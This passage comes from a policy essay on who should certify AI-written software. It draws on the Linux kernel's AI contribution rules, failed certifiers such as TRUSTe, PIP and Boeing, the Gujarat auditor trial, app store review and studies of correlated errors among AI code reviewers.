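People also want more than compensation from whoever is responsible. After the leak, somebody has to find the flaw, fix it and work out whose records went where. Acharya (2025), in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices*, describes how programmers used to learn what they needed for this because they had to adapt any code they borrowed. AI-written code already fits the project, so a programmer can accept it without working through it. The car company can call in the engineer who designed the joint, whereas the owner can ask the AI, which may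 well find the fault, but she cannot judge whether it has found all of it.

### The Linux kernel's rules on AI

The Linux kernel project has tried to preserve that knowledge while letting people use AI. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Thousands of people send in changes, called patches, and maintainers who each look after one part decide what to accept.

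According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Linux maintainers agreed at a summit in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-made patches were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. Written rules followed with Linux 7.0.

Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the work under the kernel's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this line. It requires the person who adds it to review all the AI-generated code, make sure the code complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it.

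An AI that looks for bugs has duties as well. Unless a bug is trivial, the AI must try to demonstrate that it is real, then write and test a fix. It must state whatever it could not do, and it may not send anything to the maintainers itself. The stated reason is that maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. They should also disclose:

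- which tools they used, and on which parts
- the prompts, or a summary of them after a long session
- how they tested the result

Spelling corrections and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable are exempt. A maintainer may ask for more tests, put the patch at the back of the queue, refuse it, or question the contributor until satisfied that they understand it. Contributors who cannot defend their work risk rejection without a detailed review.

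#### Why the kernel dropped its AI label

The rules at first also required a tag, "Assisted-by", with the name and version of the AI model. It lasted about half a year.

In July 2026 a developer, Christian Brauner, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", because model names gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little information. Corbet (2026), who posted the change for comment, mentioned in *coding-assistants* that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. Others wanted to abolish them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected in the Linux kernel mailing list's *Documentation* thread that the tag was already useful for many patches. Another developer asked on the list how much AI help should require the tag, since it could cover both a patch made with a single prompt and one its author had carefully reviewed. A participant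 in the list's *coding-assistants* thread pointed out that nobody could enforce the rule, because a contributor who left out the tag could deny using AI.

Linux dropped its tag for disclosing AI use because too few contributors used it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in a version under development carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was far more common. Some contributors had not heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it. Kroah-Hartman came round to removing the tag, and it was gone from the rules by November. Maintainers still want contributors to mention AI use in the message that accompanies a patch, according to a news report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). The blogger complains that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will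 be able to tell whether AI introduced them.

That is a loss for anyone tracing a model's repeated mistakes. But the kernel's rules let maintainers give AI-assisted patches extra scrutiny or lower priority, so contributors who disclosed using AI could expect slower reviews.

Contributors must still understand the code they submit. This duty is easier to enforce than a rule about AI use, because a maintainer can ask a contributor why a line is there but cannot prove that an AI wrote a patch. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in October that competence does not depend on the choice of tool, and suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers.

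The maintainers are using AI themselves to cope with the volume. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that they have a budget to review patches with Meta's models, and that they run several models on each patch to filter out problems that a model has invented.

The kernel's approach relies on contributors who can program and on an expert who checks their work before it reaches users, and the clinic owner has neither. The contributors' "full responsibility" is also narrow. A contributor who sends in bad work can lose the maintainers' trust, but the kernel's licence excludes any warranty as far as the law allows, so a hospital whose server fails should not expect compensation from whoever signed the patch. Under the EU directive, companies that sell products containing Linux are liable to people injured by those products.

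### What a signature is worth if the signer has not read the program

People ask for a signature as if it were one thing, but signers may be making quite different promises:

| The signer's promise | Must the signer understand the program? | What a stranger gains |
|---|---|---|
| I have the right to publish this | No | Less risk of a dispute over ownership |
| I have read this and can explain it | Yes | Some evidence that it is sound, and a person who can repair it |
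| I will pay if this causes harm | No | Compensation, if the signer has the money |

The kernel's rules combine the promise about rights with the promise to understand. The EU directive makes sellers pay without requiring them to sign anything. Warden gives a single owner a veto, which would be pointless if that person did not understand what they were vetoing.

The promise to understand the software is becoming harder to keep. Kemper repeats one programmer's complaint about creating 20,000 lines in 20 minutes and then spending two years debugging them. If a careful reader manages 200 lines an hour, reading those lines once takes 100 hours, 300 times as long as generating them. With so much to read, many people will sign without reading. Tan cites research that found that even people who do read miss things. The recorded approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent a week on the program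 or a minute.

A signature can be useful even when the signer doesn't fully understand what they are certifying, provided they bear the consequences of mistakes. Insurers do not read every wiring diagram in the buildings they cover, but they have good reason to send an inspector because they pay for damage. Since 2002, the chief executives of companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to certify their financial reports personally. None of them can check every transaction, so they also certify that the company has controls for catching errors and that they have evaluated them. A false certification can send them to prison.

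The clinic owner could sign something similar. She could state that a named outsider tried to reach another clinic's records on 3 March and failed, that the proof of separation passed on the version now running, and that she has insurance for a leak of nine thousand records. She can verify each of these without reading code, and she will usually know if one is false. She could not honestly state that her system is secure, because she has no way of knowing. If the form had also included a question about who had read the new download page, she would have had to write "nobody", and the hosting company could have held the page back.

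Companies could use signers as scapegoats. An employer could pay a junior programmer to approve a hundred thousand lines of code a week, then blame them after an accident. The law can discourage this by keeping the seller liable no matter who signs. Signers would then answer only for the truth of their own statements, such as that they had read the dose calculation, and a programmer who had not read it would have a strong reason not to sign.

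The insulin app has no seller to hold liable, and the parent could not compensate a family for a child's death. The families' only real protection is a signer who has understood the dosing rules, so a scheme should be strictest about the signer's promise to have understood them when nobody is selling the software.

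## Choosing who certifies

Three hundred families need the insulin app certified by someone who understands dosing, has no reason to approve a bad version and can spend weeks studying it. They are safer still if the certifier would lose something by wrongly approving it. The same four tests apply to anyone who might certify software.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Capacity | What it loses if wrong |
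|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | Knows the purpose, but may not have read the program code | None | As large as the number of makers | Whatever a customer or court can recover |
| A licensed engineer | High within a speciality | Limited, because the client chooses and pays | Tiny, since few took the US software exam | The licence |
| A government agency | High if it can hire experts | Strong | Small, with queues | Public trust, though officials rarely pay |
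| An accredited private certifier | Varies | Weak if the maker chooses and pays | Grows with demand | Accreditation, and damages if courts award them |
| An insurer | Knows losses, must hire people who know software | Strong for the harms it covers | Grows with premiums | Its own money |
| An app store or AI coding platform | Can see every version, but knows little about medicine | Mixed, because it earns money from the apps | Very large, mostly automatic | Reputation |
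| The buyer | Low in a small business | Strong | Each buyer repeats the work | Suffers part of the failure |
| An AI reviewer | Good on familiar flaws, weaker on unstated rules | Depends on who runs it | Almost unlimited | Nothing |

The insurer looks like the best certifier because it pays when it misjudges the software, though it pays only what its customer owes. In the United States, patients whose records leak often cannot win compensation, so an insurer there has little reason to check that the clinic system in case (b) keeps each clinic's records separate. The parent in case (c) has probably bought no insurance for the app, so no insurer would check it.

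Buyers can share the work. The twelve clinics could hire one assessor together, though somebody would have to organise it, and a clinic that refused to contribute would still benefit.

### Self-declaration to the US government

The US government recently tried self-declaration for software on a large scale. After a 2021 executive order, its standards institute, NIST, wrote secure development practices. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes how the White House budget office, OMB, directed agencies in 2022 and 2023 to obtain statements from software suppliers that they had followed those practices, and how CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, wrote a common form for these statements.

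A company's chief executive or a delegate signed the form, which covered practices such as securing development environments and checking for vulnerabilities. Knowingly making a false statement could be a crime. But the form concerned how the company worked, so a signer could answer truthfully and still sell a product with a serious flaw. In January 2025 President Biden ordered CISA to start verifying the statements against evidence. President Trump cancelled that order in June, before anyone could learn from the checks how many statements were true.

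On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the software attestation requirement. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still use the attestation form, but each now sets its own requirements. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will create more uncertainty for suppliers. A former Biden administration official told CyberScoop that the withdrawal was the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity.

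Nobody seems to have compared software from companies that signed with software from those that did not, so the episode is poor evidence about whether such statements make software safer. Their clearest benefit is legal, because a prosecutor or customer can take action over a false one. Legal action works better against a large supplier than against the clinic owner, who has little money and could sign in good faith without knowing that her system leaks.

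### Certifiers that failed

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals meant to show visitors that the site was trustworthy. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compared sites holding the best-known seal, from the company TRUSTe, with other popular sites. Edelman measured trustworthiness with SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of more than 500,000 sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

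Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious shop gains much more from a seal than a well-known one does, so if the certifier barely checks, dubious sites will be the keenest to apply. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Edelman was on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which measured some things that a privacy seal didn't cover. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual review more than 1,000 times. A voluntary badge for AI-built apps would attract the same kind of applicant unless the certifier turned many of them away.

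The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to some 300,000 to 400,000 women and filled many of the implants with a cheaper silicone that no regulator had approved. TÜV Rheinland, the descendant of the German boiler associations, was the notified body that checked PIP's quality system. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never tested an implant or examined the business records. PIP's staff hid the evidence before visits. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

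Deception also played a part in the cladding and insulation certificates that the Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined after the 2017 fire. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, had approved a combustible cladding panel and an insulation board. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence* reports that the Inquiry accepted that the manufacturers had deceived the BBA, but still found that the BBA lacked rigour and independence. Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell* quotes the Inquiry on the BBA's "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers". The Inquiry also criticised the UK Accreditation Service, which was supposed to check certifiers, so the second layer of checking had failed too.

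The Inquiry recommended that a public regulator take over issuing the certificates. The British government declined in 2025, arguing that a regulator that issued certificates would have a conflict of interest in policing them.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an agency lets the maker do the checking. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees who still answered to Boeing managers. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known of the change. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congress then required the FAA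 to approve each delegated employee and banned managers from interfering with those employees.

Delegating work to Boeing made some sense, because its engineers knew the aircraft far better than the FAA's did. But an agency that delegates enough work can lose the expertise to notice when the delegates are wrong.

### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial tested how often paid certifiers skew their results and whether a different arrangement would help, neither of which scandals can show. Factories in Gujarat that were likely to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

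The system's rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed qualifications and a fresh certificate every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

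The researchers randomly put 233 of the 473 eligible factories into a new system and left 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, 45,000 rupees per audit |
| Back-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
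| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000, 40,000 or 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings matched the back-checks |

Towards the end, the colleges also secretly back-checked factories in the old system. Under that system, 29% of readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

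Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and did not require more honest auditors.

Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system. The worst polluters made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Honest reports might have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them.

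The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so a government would have to find a lasting source. A second team can repeat a pollution reading within days, and it can also repeat an attempt to reach another clinic's records, but it might honestly disagree with the first team about whether a dose is safe.

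### Rules for choosing and paying certifiers

**Makers should pay into a fund that pays the certifier.** The steamboat act of 1852 worked in much the same way. Owners paid fees to customs, and inspectors drew a salary. For AI-built software, hosting companies could collect the money as part of their charges. The certifier's fee must cover the cost of an honest check, because a certifier who loses money on each one will start to skip them.

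**Someone other than the maker should assign the certifier.** The choice could be random among accredited certifiers with the right expertise. If the certifier refuses a product, the maker should be able to appeal, but should have to disclose the refusal when applying to another certifier.

**Certifiers should collect their own evidence.** PIP's certifier relied on documents and announced visits, and the BBA relied on what manufacturers told it. A software certifier should get the live version from the hosting company, because the maker could submit a cleaned-up copy.

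**A public body should repeat a random sample of the certifiers' work.** If a certifier wrongly passes 29% of products, nine random repeat checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false pass (1 − 0.71⁹). If it wrongly passes 5%, it takes 59 checks to have the same chance. Doing 59 checks a year on each of ten certifiers, at 100 hours per check, would take 59,000 hours, or only about 37 full-time assessors. One false pass may be an honest mistake, so the penalty should depend on the rate of false passes.

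**Certifiers should be liable for checks they claimed to have done.** In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of medical devices at least once every five years. A Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent towards some PIP victims in 2021, more than a decade after the scandal broke. Liability that arrives so late gives certifiers little day-to-day incentive to be careful, so it can only supplement back-checks. Certifiers who fear lawsuits may also refuse unusual products, including useful ones like the insulin app.

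### What app stores and coding platforms check

Apple reviewed about 7.8 million app submissions in 2024 and rejected about 1.9 million. Google reported blocking about 2.36 million apps from its store that year. Apple's reviewers and automated tools look for crashes, malware, misleading descriptions, privacy violations and breaches of its payment rules. Developers submit the finished app without its source code, and much of what matters for a system like the clinic owner's happens on a server that Apple never sees.

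Apple also has a rule that covers case (c). It accepts drug-dosage calculators only from bodies such as drug manufacturers, hospitals and universities, or with approval from a regulator such as the FDA. The rule would keep the parent's insulin app out of the store without anyone examining the dosing calculation. But families could still install the app themselves, and a hospital's faulty calculator might get through.

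Coding platforms can see more than Apple does because they hold the program code and often the database. In May 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for the rival service Replit, reported that 170 of 1,645 apps built with Lovable exposed users' data to strangers because the database rules that should have separated users were missing or wrong. Lovable had just introduced a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether such rules existed, so a rule that let everyone in would pass. Lovable has since begun selling attack tests, and platforms can now do much better than that first scan.

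A platform's bigger problem is its conflict of interest. If it holds back an app, the customer may move to a competitor that doesn't. Its own login system may also be at fault, as in the clinic system's leak, so if it certified its customers' apps, it would also be certifying its own work. Platforms are better suited to enforcement, because they can refuse to publish a risky app until it has a valid certificate from someone else. Every large platform would need to follow the same rule, or the riskiest makers would move to one that didn't.

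### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI reviewers have improved quickly, but Sun and colleagues' agents still missed about three in ten of the flaws in their own programs. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It tested whether models would correct the same error when it was presented as part of their own earlier answer and when it was presented as someone else's work. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to correct the error when it appeared to be their own, a gap the paper calls a "blind spot". For Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models tested, the figure was 41.4%. A certifier can easily avoid some of this blind spot by giving the program to a fresh copy of the model as someone else's work.

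A different model should help more if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models do, using more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a third or less, since such questions usually have at least three wrong answers. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so better reviewers may be more likely to miss the same problems.

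*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even closer match in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, roughly the rate in Sun's experiment. If *p* is that share and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss a given flaw with probability *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

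| Correlation between the reviewers | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% |
| 0.2 (about that of two human forecasters) | 13% |
| 0.77 (the AI forecasters) | 25% |

At the highest correlation, the second reviewer reduces the missed flaws only from 30% to 25%.

These correlations come from quizzes and forecasts and may not carry over to reviewing program code. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that across 24 models, the largest shared pattern of errors beyond general ability came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small model. So part of the apparent agreement in multiple-choice tests may have nothing to do with shared knowledge. Human programmers share blind spots too, as the experiments with separately written programs that Leveson described showed.

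Until someone measures how often different AI models miss the same real vulnerabilities, a certifier should assume that they often do. It should use an AI reviewer from a different developer than the one whose model wrote the program, along with methods that fail in other ways, such as proof checkers or a person trying to attack the program. It should also test its AI reviewers regularly on programs with planted flaws.

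An AI reviewer can't be the certifier, because it has no licence, money or reputation to lose. The organisation that relies on its verdict should sign the certificate and be accountable for it. If the maker runs the reviewer, chooses the prompt and submits only the best result, the certificate is a self-declaration.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way to combine private expertise with public control. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark works at the AI company Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. Their system divides the work:

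1. A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch.
4. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

The regulators would compete on cost and convenience, and the licence would guarantee quality. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in new methods of checking. A government could also oversee five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies.

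Hadfield and Clark list many risks in their own proposal. A regulator could win customers by being lenient. A field with only a few companies could not support several competing regulators. Governments might neglect their oversight, as they did with Boeing and with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were also shielded from liability for mistakes. Governments would still have to hire experts to judge the regulators. Hadfield and Clark reply that good design can manage these risks and that competitors have a reason to expose one another's cheating.

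Gujarat is a warning here because its auditors were private, state-certified and competing with each other, and the competition drove prices below the cost of honest work. The quality of audits held up only once somebody repeated the measurements. Results are also harder to measure for software than for cars. A serious leak may happen once in several years and go unnoticed for longer, so a government that waited for outcomes would learn too late which regulators were lax. It would need to back-check the products themselves. Letting companies choose their regulator also gives up the random assignment of auditors, which was part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

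Several US states have begun to build parts of such a system. California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyzes the first bill as it stood in July. Under that version, a new commission would write both minimum standards and more demanding voluntary ones, and set procedures for removing auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest.

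The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned of rules unique to California. Illinois has gone further by requiring annual audits of the largest AI developers, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would license the organisations that audit them.

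An earlier version of the California proposal offered certified companies some protection from lawsuits, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). That would make certification attractive, but would also make a lenient certifier much more valuable to companies. If the certifier were wrong, an injured person could lose the right to sue the maker.

These laws cover AI models and products that contain them. An AI wrote the clinic system, but the system contains no AI model, so California's registered auditors would have no role in checking it. The same institutions could certify AI-built software if legislators widened their remit.

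### A certifier for each case

The chore rota in case (a) needs no certifier. The hosting company scans it and asks the adult who made it a few questions about who uses it and what it stores. The harm that further checks could prevent is too small to justify them.

For the clinic system in case (b), the best choice is an accredited private certifier assigned at random and paid from a fund. The owner can't judge her own system, the clinics lack the expertise, and a government agency would take too long to reach a product of this size. The hosting company has a conflict of interest, but it can refuse to publish the system without a certificate.

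Certification has to be affordable for a business that earns €1,500 a month. If an assessor charges €100 an hour, a 100-hour assessment would cost more than half of a year's income. But if a laboratory has already certified the platform's separation of records, the assessor can concentrate on the rest, such as the pages that display allergies and any way around the platform's rule. Twenty hours would cost €2,000, about 11% of a year's income. An AI reviewer could do the first pass, and the data protection authority could recheck a sample of each certifier's work.

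The insulin app in case (c) needs different certifiers before and after the parent shares it. While one child uses it at home, the child's doctor should agree to the dose limit and the pump should enforce it. No one else needs to approve the app, because the parent supervises it and no other family is at risk.

Once the parent wants to share the app, the government's medical device regulator should decide whether to certify it, advised by an engineer and a diabetes specialist who have studied the dosing rules. A mistake can kill a child, and liability would put the least pressure on a private certifier here because there is no seller to sue. There are also few enough such apps for an agency to examine each one. The parent probably couldn't manage the application alone, but could hand the app to a non-profit, as the Loop community did with Tidepool. A small levy on insulin pumps could pay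 for the review.

The pump's manufacturer would then have to accept commands from every version the regulator had approved and refuse all others. The manufacturer should not decide which apps to approve, because many pump manufacturers sell their own dosing software and would gain by keeping a free competitor out.
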